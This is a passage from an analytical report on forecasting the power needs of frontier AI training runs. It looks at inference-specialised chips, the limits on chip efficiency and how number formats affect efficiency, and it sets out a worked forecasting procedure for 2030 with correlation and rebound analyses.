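$$\frac{80}{2B} + 0.15 \quad \text{with separate memory,} \qquad \frac{9.6}{2B} + 0.15 \quad \text{with on-chip memory.}$$

When a chip generates one answer for one user, *B* is 1, and on-chip memory cuts the energy from about 40 picojoules to 5. In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens together. Even with a *B* of 1,000, on-chip memory cuts the energy only from 0.19 to 0.155 picojoules, so the saving falls from eightfold to 1.2-fold. This sketch ignores the movement of data other than weights, but in Google's test of TPU v4 with and without its large on-chip memory, the memory gave a similar gain of 1.24 times.

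| Design | Where the weights are | Main limits | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq's LPU | On the chip | 0.5 GB of memory per chip | Sold for inference |
| Cerebras's wafer | On the chip, or fetched from outside | 44 GB per wafer, special manufacturing | Possible |
| d-Matrix | In or beside circuits that do arithmetic | Amount of fast memory | Sold for inference |
| Taalas's HC1 | Wired into the circuits | Runs one model | Impossible |

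Memory on the processor takes up expensive silicon, so there is little of it. A rack of Groq's latest chips holds 256 of them and 128 GB of memory, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026). Running a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with 8-bit weights would take more than 800 chips just to store the weights. Training it would take far more, because training also stores a gradient and several other values for each weight. At 16 bytes per weight, a common figure for 16-bit training, the model would need 6.5 terabytes, or about 13,000 chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 GPUs, so memory capacity alone doesn't rule this out, but the chips would have little room left for intermediate results.

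Cerebras makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer. *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024) describes the third version as 57 times the size of an H100, with 44 GB of memory. That is about 0.8 GB for each H100-sized piece of silicon. TSMC had to develop a special process to connect the dozens of dies on a wafer, which may limit production. Cerebras has trained language models with up to 13 billion parameters on an earlier wafer, but it kept the weights in separate memory units, which loses part of the advantage of storing them on the chip.

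Shafiq and Biewer single out d-Matrix as a company whose approach could cut power demand enough to make existing forecasts too high. They could well be right about total demand, since inference uses a large share of AI's power. But a forecast for training runs would change only if the approach also worked for training.

Taalas's chips avoid fetching weights altogether. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) explains that they represent a model's weights and the flow of data between them directly in transistors. A chip with fixed weights can't train a model, because training changes the weights at every step. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) notes that users can still change the length of text the model handles and add low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust its behaviour.

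A fixed model also goes out of date. When Taalas announced its first chip, the HC1, in February 2026, the model inside it was 19 months old. According to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026), turning a new model into a chip takes two months, which would reduce this problem. Chip area also limits model size. The HC1 holds 8 billion parameters on 815 square millimetres, about the area of an H100, so a model with 405 billion would need around 50 such chips at the same density.

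### Results from 2026

Nvidia now sells Groq's chips alongside its own GPUs. It announced in August 2026 that the Groq rack, called LPX, was in full production (NVIDIA, 2026). The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured LPX at 3,400 tokens a second running Gemma 4 31B, an open model, with 100,000 tokens of context. Nvidia says LPX is four times as responsive as the nearest alternative. According to Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents*, the first customers are the cloud companies Nebius and CoreWeave and the AI developer SpaceXAI.

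The benchmark measured speed, and Nvidia published no power measurement with the result. On its product page, Nvidia claims that adding LPX to its Vera Rubin systems raises throughput per megawatt by up to 35 times for trillion-parameter models, but it labels the figure a projection.

Nvidia's own presentation suggests that such gains don't carry over to training. ServeTheHome reports that LPX raised performance up to fivefold when each user needed answers very quickly. But the system's total throughput efficiency fell as the LPUs did more work, and GPUs remained the most efficient option when only total throughput mattered. Training is that kind of work, because nobody waits for an individual token. The 35-fold claim can still be right for very fast responses, where GPUs alone do badly. LPX also relies on GPUs to process the prompt and to handle the attention step when generating the answer.

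LPX does bear out Shafiq and Biewer's concern about comparability. Each rack is rated at 315 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so a count of chip supply would record it as about 159 H100-equivalents. A forecaster who treated those as available for training would overestimate training capacity. (Dean's AI 2027 forecast, with its allowance for a wave of inference chips, has the same problem.)

Taalas reports even higher speeds than Groq, though on a much smaller model. By its own measurement, its HC1 produces more than 17,000 tokens a second for one user on Llama 3.1 8B. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a contractor for Taalas, puts Cerebras at about 2,000 tokens a second on the same model and Groq at about 600. Part of the gain comes from using very few bits for each number. Willison's *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026) reports a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit formats,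 and Kaitchup acknowledges that these clearly reduce the model's quality.

The HC1's speed doesn't require much arithmetic. At two operations per parameter for each token, it performs

$$17{,}000 \times 2 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.7 \times 10^{14}$$

operations a second for that user, about a quarter of an H100's 16-bit peak. A GPU answering one user is slow because it spends most of its time waiting for weights. CNX Software reports that the HC1 also draws a tenth of the power of Cerebras's chip, but energy per token can't be worked out from speeds for a single user, since the other chips can serve many users at once.

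Large chip companies are investing in these designs to supplement their GPUs. In August 2026, AMD (2026) agreed to acquire Taalas and said it would combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs for inference. The biggest orders are still for GPUs. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) describes a partnership in which Anthropic will deploy up to 2 GW of MI455X GPUs.

Inference chips could still help with training, because some of the work in a training run is inference. Developers train models partly by having them generate many answers and rewarding the good ones. If generating those answers used 40% of a run's energy and a new chip did it with a fifth as much, the run would need 68% of its original energy, a one-time efficiency gain of about 1.5 times. The HC1 couldn't do this work because the model changes during training. Groq's chips could, but total throughput matters most when generating answers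 in bulk, which favours GPUs.

A company could also move its inference to new chips and use the freed GPUs for training. Its training compute would then rise without any change in training efficiency.

### Would a jump last?

If a new design made training several times as efficient, forecasts based on the old trend would be badly wrong for a while. A fivefold jump equals six and a half years of growth at 28% a year. But the jump wouldn't necessarily make later growth faster, just as growth didn't clearly speed up after matrix units arrived. The different designs also depend on the same manufacturing advances, since TSMC makes chips for Taalas, Cerebras and Nvidia, so their future growth rates are linked.

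Bitcoin mining went through a similar change earlier. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) used datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to estimate how much performance a chip should gain from better and more numerous transistors alone. They divided each specialised chip's actual gain by that estimate to get the part due to everything else, including design and software, which they call the chip specialisation return.

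In chips built only for Bitcoin mining, performance per unit of area rose 510-fold in less than four years. Transistors accounted for a factor of 307, which leaves a factor of 1.7 for specialisation. Performance rose about 600,000-fold from an early CPU to the best mining chip, so the earlier move from CPUs to mining chips contributed a factor of roughly 1,000. Fuchs and Wentzlaff call the gain from this kind of move a non-recurring boost.

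Other applications gave more mixed results. Over six years, the energy efficiency of GPUs in computer games improved about 5- to 7.5-fold, and specialisation contributed at most a factor of 1.5. But for two image-recognition networks running on reprogrammable chips, the specialisation return rose by a factor of up to 6 within a few years. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute this rise to the field being young and expect the return to level off.

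Neural networks also give chip designers more freedom than Bitcoin does. Mining chips must all compute the same fixed function exactly, and SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, gives this as one reason that better designs have brought them only small gains. A neural network can work with numbers that have fewer bits, and developers can change the network itself to suit the chip.

The paper calls the point at which these gains run out the "accelerator wall". For neural networks on reprogrammable chips, it projected a remaining energy-efficiency gain of only 2.7 to 3.5 times. That projection assumed transistors would stop improving after the 5-nanometre process, but manufacturers have since moved to 3 nanometres. The study also includes no GPUs with matrix units, and it attributes most of the benefit of extra transistors to manufacturing, even when designers use them for parallel circuits.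 It is stronger evidence that specialisation gains come in jumps than that AI chips face any particular ceiling.

### Would a different unit help?

Hawkins and Vuduc (2025), in *Back to Bits*, propose replacing FLOP with a unit from information theory. They treat a computation as a communication channel and measure its mutual information, which is how much its output reveals about its input. A chip's rating is the most information it could process:

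$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

Here *X* is the input, *Y* is the output and *p*(*x*) is the probability of each input. Multiplying *C* by the number of operations per second gives a speed in bits per second. Multiplying two 8-bit integers can process up to 16 bits, while a yes-or-no comparison yields at most 1. Multiplying by a number already known to be zero counts as 0 bits, so sparsity does not add to the measured speed.

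For ordinary chips, this roughly means multiplying operations by the number of bits in the format, as US export rules and Epoch's price study already do. The finer corrections are tiny; for example, redundant codes take up only about 2% of the standard 16-bit format's capacity.

Measuring compute in bits instead of FLOP makes little difference to a power forecast. Suppose a developer switches a run on H100s from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The run takes half as long, because the chips do the same number of FLOP at twice the speed. The result is the same in bits, since the work halves and the chips' speed stays the same. Counting in bits would help to expose vendors' claims that compare 4-bit speeds with 16-bit ones. But a forecaster who switched to bits would have to re-estimate the whole history of training compute, and developers don't always publish the formats they used. A forecaster who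 mixed the units, by dividing a trend in FLOP by an efficiency measured in bits, would miss all of the gain from 8-bit training.

The unit also works poorly for Taalas's design. A weight wired into a chip is known in advance, so it carries no information. Multiplying an 8-bit input by a fixed weight would count for at most 8 bits, while the same multiplication on a GPU, which reads the weight from memory, could count for 16, so the hard-wired chip would get a lower rating for the same work.

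### How much room physics leaves

Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional digital chips could become about 207 times as energy-efficient as the H100 before reaching a physical limit. They add up the least energy that an operation could use in two places:

$$E = \underbrace{Q_S \times N_T}_{\text{transistors}} + \underbrace{C_L \times L \times N \times V^2}_{\text{wires}}$$

*Q*_S is the heat released each time a transistor switches, and *N*_T is the number of switches per operation. For the wires, *C*_L is the capacitance per unit of length (how much charge a wire holds at a given voltage), *L* is the average length, *N* is the number of wires charged and *V* is the voltage. None of the limiting values is known precisely, so Ho and colleagues drew them at random from plausible ranges, such as 30 to 3,000 for the number of switches per operation.

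The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Dividing this by 16, the square of the fourfold difference in bits, makes it comparable with the H100's 16-bit efficiency and gives a figure 207 times as high. Savings from moving to shorter number formats would therefore come on top of this 207-fold gain. One standard deviation is a factor of 5 in either direction, which puts the gain between about 40-fold and 1,000-fold.

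| Possible gain over the H100 | Years at 30% a year | Years at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 times | 14 | 9 |
| 207 times | 20 | 13 |
| 1,000 times | 26 | 17 |

If efficiency grows 30% a year from the level of the H100, released in 2022, it would reach the central limit in the early 2040s. At 50% a year, it would get there around 2036. Even with a low limit and fast growth, efficiency wouldn't reach the limit until about 2032, so these limits are no reason to lower a forecast for 2030. But progress would probably slow before reaching them, because the last savings are likely to be the hardest to achieve.

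Simplifying chips could provide only part of the efficiency gains that are still possible. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock tick. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic. Even a third is about ten times as many as a bare multiplier needs. The energy saving may be much smaller than tenfold, since idle transistors use little power. Dally's estimates suggest that removing instruction overhead from matrix operations would save less than a fifth of their energy.

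The 207-fold estimate formally excludes chips that compute inside their memory. But it already assumes that data travels only the short distances within an arithmetic unit, so a chip that eliminates memory traffic would move closer to the limit without raising it. Even if wires used no energy, the energy used by transistors would still hold the central limit to about 4 times the current estimate. Going much further would take circuits that the estimate doesn't cover, either analogue ones or reversible ones, which recover most of the energy that ordinary transistors lose as heat.

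## How should performance-per-watt data enter a forecast?

Performance per watt should enter a forecast once, as a growth rate for a fixed number format, applied to a real training run with known power and compute. If the starting point is Llama 3.1's 27 MW, a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would need 3 to 10 GW under plausible efficiency assumptions. Better chips lower that figure only if the developer's compute target is fixed. If power is the limit, the developer can use better chips to do a larger training run on the same power.

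### The procedure

1. Name the quantity to forecast and the constraint that binds, whether power, chips or money.
2. Choose one number format for both the starting run and the efficiency trend.
3. Average the efficiency of different chips according to their share of the training fleet's power.
4. Add each change of number format as a single step with a date.
5. Include overhead and utilisation once.
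6. Write down which gains the trend already contains, and add only the others.

The first step also requires separating training from inference. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who used the 4.6-fold figure for training would greatly overestimate progress.

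Weighting chips by anything other than power gives the wrong average. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical year in which Nvidia sells a million H100s, each needing 1,500 watts of computing equipment, and a million A100s, each needing 1,000 watts. The H100s then use 60% of the power. On this basis, an H100 delivers 0.66 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt at 16 bits and an A100 delivers 0.31 × 10¹², so the fleet's average is

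$$0.6 \times 0.66 + 0.4 \times 0.31 \approx 0.52$$

in the same units. Weighting by the number of chips would give 0.49, and weighting by computing capacity would give 0.58. For a single training run, the forecaster should use the efficiency of the chips in that run and ignore the fleet.

The efficiency gain also depends on the age of those chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 2024 on a chip from 2022, so a forecast for a 2030 run should include six years of efficiency growth only if that run also uses two-year-old chips. With one-year-old chips, it should include seven years, and at 28% a year the gain would be 5.6-fold instead of 4.4-fold.

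### Dating a change of format

A new number format doubles a run's efficiency all at once, when the developer switches to it. At Epoch's 2024 growth rates, a run in 2027 would need about 510 MW in 16-bit arithmetic or 260 MW in 8-bit. Spreading the doubling evenly over six years gives 360 MW, which is wrong in both cases. It also keeps adding 12% a year to efficiency after 2030, although the switch can happen only once.

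Past switches between numeric formats offer some guidance on when developers might adopt new ones. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) examined the formats used to train notable models. Two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, each reached half of new models in about three years and became the default within five. If 8-bit training follows the same pattern, it could be standard by around 2028.

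The largest training runs have probably switched to 8-bit formats sooner than most. Epoch AI found that early adopters of a new format were often in the top tenth of models by training compute that year. Its *AI Chip Sales* database, updated in November 2026, counts computing capacity at 8 bits partly because Epoch understands that major AI companies now widely use 8-bit formats for training. A forecast that starts from Llama 3.1 can still include the doubling from the switch to 8 bits, but one that starts from a 2026 frontier run probably can't, unless the developer has said the run used 16 bits.

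Four-bit training would be another step. Epoch thinks it may eventually become the main format but notes that training is hard to keep stable at such low precision. Four-bit training therefore belongs in a separate scenario with its own date and probability.

### Including overhead once

The 27 MW for Llama 3.1 already covers servers, networking and cooling. The run's compute is the number of operations it performed, so it already reflects utilisation. Multiplying a power forecast based on this run by a PUE of 1.2 would count overhead twice and raise the estimate by 20%, and dividing by 40% utilisation would multiply it by 2.5. A forecaster needs a separate factor only for a change from this run, such as utilisation rising from 40% to 50%.

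Epoch's datasets treat overhead differently, which makes this mistake easy to make. Its chip sales data count only the chips' thermal design power, which Epoch AI put at more than 10 GW in total. A data centre needs roughly twice its chips' rated power according to the Epoch AI database, or about 2.5 times according to Epoch's December 2025 breakdown. Epoch's estimate of 30 GW for the world's AI data centres already includes this overhead.

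### The worked example

Epoch's 2024 forecast supplies the inputs. The 2030 run performs 5,000 times as many operations as Llama 3.1 and lasts 3 times as long, or 216 days. Without any improvement in efficiency it would need

$$\frac{27 \text{ MW} \times 5{,}000}{3} = 45 \text{ GW}$$

The forecaster then divides 45 GW by the efficiency gain over six years. The last column of the table instead gives the compute that a fixed 5 GW would support over the same 216 days.

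| Efficiency growth per year | Format in 2030 | Total gain | Power for 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Compute from 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 16-bit | 4.4 | 10 GW | 0.9 × 10²⁹ |
| 1.28 | 8-bit | 8.8 | 5.1 GW | 1.9 × 10²⁹ |
| 1.40 | 16-bit | 7.5 | 6.0 GW | 1.6 × 10²⁹ |
| 1.40 | 8-bit | 15 | 3.0 GW | 3.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 1.28, with an extra 2 for custom chips | 8-bit | 18 | 2.6 GW | 3.7 × 10²⁹ |

Both rows that use the 1.28 rate without the extra factor are internally consistent, because that rate excludes gains from shorter number formats and Meta trained Llama 3.1 at 16 bits.

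The rows at 1.40 are coherent only if the 40% trend excludes the one-time jump from matrix units. Whether it does depends on when the trend starts, which is uncertain. If the trend includes the jump, 3 GW is too low. The 6 GW in the third row is close to the 6.1 GW that would result from 28% growth and a partly successful switch to 8 bits, with a 1.67-fold gain instead of a doubling. That match is a coincidence and doesn't make the 40% trend a measure of gains from 8-bit arithmetic.

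The 5 GW case is the best central estimate. The 10 GW case requires the largest developers to stay with 16-bit training, which now looks unlikely. The 3 GW case requires both a full doubling from 8-bit arithmetic and chips that improve faster than Nvidia's recent flagships have.

The last row mistakenly adds a factor of 2 because custom chips are supposedly twice as efficient as GPUs, which halves the power estimate from 5.1 to 2.6 GW. If a developer built a 2.6 GW site on this basis, the run would take 432 days instead of 216, longer than the year that Epoch considers a realistic maximum.

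The 40% trend already covers "leading GPUs and TPUs", so adding a factor of 2 for specialised chips would count some of their gain twice. It would turn a 15-fold gain into a 30-fold one and cut the power estimate to 1.5 GW. An extra factor would be justified if the 2030 run moved from GPUs to custom chips twice as efficient as GPUs of the same age. Current figures don't support a gap that large, since Epoch rates the GB200 above Google's recent TPUs in performance per megawatt.

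### When power is the limit

The site's power is fixed at 5 GW in every row of the table, so efficiency changes only the compute, which ranges from about 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP with a 4.4-fold gain to over 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP with a 15-fold gain. The developer would use any power saved by better chips to train a larger model, so none of the 5 GW would become available to the utility.

(Epoch's own calculation for a 5 GW campus comes out lower. It implies about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 216 days with 8-bit training, because Epoch rounds the hardware gain down to 4 and appears to assume utilisation of about 34%, against 38% for Llama 3.1.)

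Growth rates work in the same way:

$$\text{compute growth} = \text{power growth} \times \text{efficiency growth} \times \text{duration growth}$$

If each year the power available to the largest training run grew by a factor of 1.6, efficiency by 1.28 and duration by 1.2, training compute would grow by a factor of about 2.5, far below the historical 4 to 5. If efficiency grew by 1.40 instead, compute would grow by about 2.7. When power is the limit, a percentage error in projected efficiency therefore causes the same percentage error in the compute forecast.

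If a shortage of chips limited the run, better performance per watt would reduce the power it needs but leave its compute unchanged. With 8-bit training, the 2030 run needs chips equal to about 13 million H100s. If the developer could get only 10 million H100-equivalents, the run would perform 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP and need 3.9 GW. Chips that drew half as much power at the same speed would cut this to 1.9 GW. H100-equivalents suit this calculation reasonably well, because Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed usually matters more than memory bandwidth.

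The evidence doesn't clearly show which constraint will bind first. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch expected power to bind first, followed by chips. In December 2025, however, Epoch researchers argued in an article listed on Epoch AI's energy page that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a topic page updated in November 2026, reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Money seems less likely to have been the tightest limit so far, at least for the leading companies. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. EPRI cites 2.4-fold annual growth in the cost of training frontier models.

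A careful forecaster would therefore estimate the largest run that each constraint allows and use the smallest of the three. Only the power estimate depends directly on performance per watt.

### Inputs that move together

Dividing compute growth by efficiency growth treats the two as independent. EPRI warns that efficiency and training time can both affect compute growth, but its simulation samples the three growth rates independently. A simulated case with rapid efficiency gains is therefore no more likely than any other to have fast compute growth.

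Correlations are easy to add. Let σ_C, σ_E and σ_T be the standard deviations of the yearly growth rates of compute, efficiency and training time on a logarithmic scale, and let ρ be the correlation between two of them. If efficiency and training time are uncorrelated with each other, the variance of power growth is

$$\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_E^2 + \sigma_T^2 - 2\rho_{CE}\,\sigma_C\sigma_E - 2\rho_{CT}\,\sigma_C\sigma_T$$

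The correlation terms have minus signs because higher efficiency and longer training times both reduce power, partly cancelling the effect of compute growth when they all grow quickly together. The table uses the standard deviations reconstructed earlier from EPRI's ranges (0.094, 0.041 and 0.026) and starts from EPRI's figure of 80 MW in 2025.

| Correlation assumed | Power of the largest run in 2030, 10th to 90th percentile |
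|---|---|
| None, as in EPRI's simulation | 4.6–18 GW |
| 0.5 between compute and efficiency | 5.2–16 GW |
| 0.5 between compute and both other factors | 5.7–14 GW |
| −0.5 between compute and efficiency | 4.1–20 GW |

(The first row differs slightly from EPRI's 4 to 16 GW, which matches its rounded growth rates.)

A positive correlation is easier to justify, since better chips let developers do more training with the same power. A negative one is possible during a boom, when developers short of compute might keep old, inefficient chips running. Either way, the range changes only moderately, because most of it comes from uncertainty about compute growth.

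Correlation matters much more once a forecaster learns how fast chips are improving. In EPRI's model, raising efficiency growth from 33% to 52% a year halves the central estimate for 2030, from about 13 GW to 6.4 GW. With a correlation of 0.5, the same news should also raise the forecast of compute growth. The expected change in compute growth for each unit of change in efficiency growth, again on a logarithmic scale, is

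$$\rho_{CE} \times \frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_E} = 0.5 \times \frac{0.094}{0.041} \approx 1.15$$

This is more than 1, so faster efficiency growth would slightly raise the power forecast. A correlation of about 0.44 would be enough to cancel the saving. A forecaster who doesn't know this correlation can still give a sensible range for 2030, but can't say how a breakthrough in chip efficiency would change it.

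The link between compute and training time is also uncertain. EPRI's data offer a little evidence against a strong link. Training time grew by 26% a year for notable models overall and by about 50% a year for frontier models, but compute grew slightly faster for notable models, at 4.6 times a year compared with 4.2 for frontier models. The comparison is weak because the trends cover different periods.

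Chip progress can also affect training time. EPRI cites an estimate that a run longer than 14 to 15 months would lose out to one that started later with better hardware and algorithms. Faster progress shortens that limit. The 216-day run in the worked example is well within it, but if competition cut the run to 108 days, the power needed would rise from 5.1 to 10 GW.

### Do efficiency gains raise total compute?

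Economists use the term rebound effect for savings that disappear because people use more of something when it becomes more efficient. Let *k* be the efficiency gain and *r* the strength of the rebound. Compute then rises by a factor of *k*ʳ, and power changes by

$$k^{\,r-1}$$

For the 8-bit doubling in the worked example, *k* is 2. With no rebound (*r* = 0), power falls from 10 GW to 5.1 GW. With *r* = 0.5, it falls only to 7.2 GW, and compute rises by 41%. With *r* = 1, compute doubles and power stays at 10 GW. If *r* is above 1, the efficiency gain increases power use. If the power supply is fixed, *r* must equal 1, whatever developers prefer.

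The kind of efficiency gain also affects the rebound. EPRI points out that shorter number formats raise output per chip as well as per watt. A developer with a fixed number of chips who switches to 8 bits can do twice as many operations with the same power and almost the same budget. The developer then has little reason to use less power, unless they want a fixed amount of compute.

A chip that draws less power at the same speed and price should cause a smaller rebound when money is the limit, because electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that building and running new power plants would add up to 20% to the $30,000 cost of an H100. At 20%, halving the chip's power use would cut the total cost by about 8%. The same budget would buy 9% more chips, and total power use would still fall by 45%. Epoch expected the cost of power to reach 40% of the cost of chips by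 2030, because operations per dollar were improving faster than operations per watt. Even then, halving each chip's power use would let the same budget buy only 17% more chips, and total power use would fall by 42%.

The historical evidence fits a large rebound but doesn't measure it. EPRI notes that each year, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold, while total training compute has grown about fourfold. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, every large US cloud company announced substantial increases in AI investment for that year. But compute might have grown just as fast without better algorithms, and the companies may have planned their budgets before R1 came out.

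Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold each year. OpenAI clearly didn't use better chips to hold its power demand steady. But nobody knows how much power it would have bought if chips hadn't improved, so we can't calculate *r* from these figures. Measuring the rebound would require data on how developers' purchases respond to changes in the cost of compute, separated from the general rise in demand for AI.

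EPRI also reasons that a sudden gain in chip efficiency might not speed up compute growth straight away, because a larger training run needs more data and preliminary experiments. Power use could then fall below trend for a while before catching up.

### Data that would improve forecasts

Better data on number formats would help most, because the format can change a power estimate by a factor of 2. Epoch AI could identify the training format for only 272 of 837 notable models, and the unknowns include many recent high-profile models. Developers could fill this gap by stating which format they used for most of the arithmetic. If they also reported the share of the work that stayed in longer formats, forecasters could work out how much of the twofold gain each run achieved.

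A list of the nine chips behind the 40% trend, with their release dates and formats, would be almost as useful. Over six years, the difference between 28% and 40% growth changes the power estimate by a factor of 1.7. Epoch must already have this list, so publishing it should be easy.

Forecasters need published power ratings for custom chips. Epoch AI's hardware database now covers more than 180 accelerators, but Epoch AI says its columns are often empty because some information is unavailable or doesn't apply. A rating for the whole server would be better than one for the chip alone, since the overhead of custom systems may differ from that of Nvidia's. Power measured during a large training run would be better still.

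The makeup of training fleets is also uncertain. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it uses, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and an assumed price per chip. For Nvidia, Epoch's model gave 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, about 15% fewer than the 3 million Nvidia reported. Epoch has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon's Trainium. Sales figures also don't show which chips companies use for training rather than inference, so even a perfect count of chips sold would leave the weights for a training forecast uncertain.
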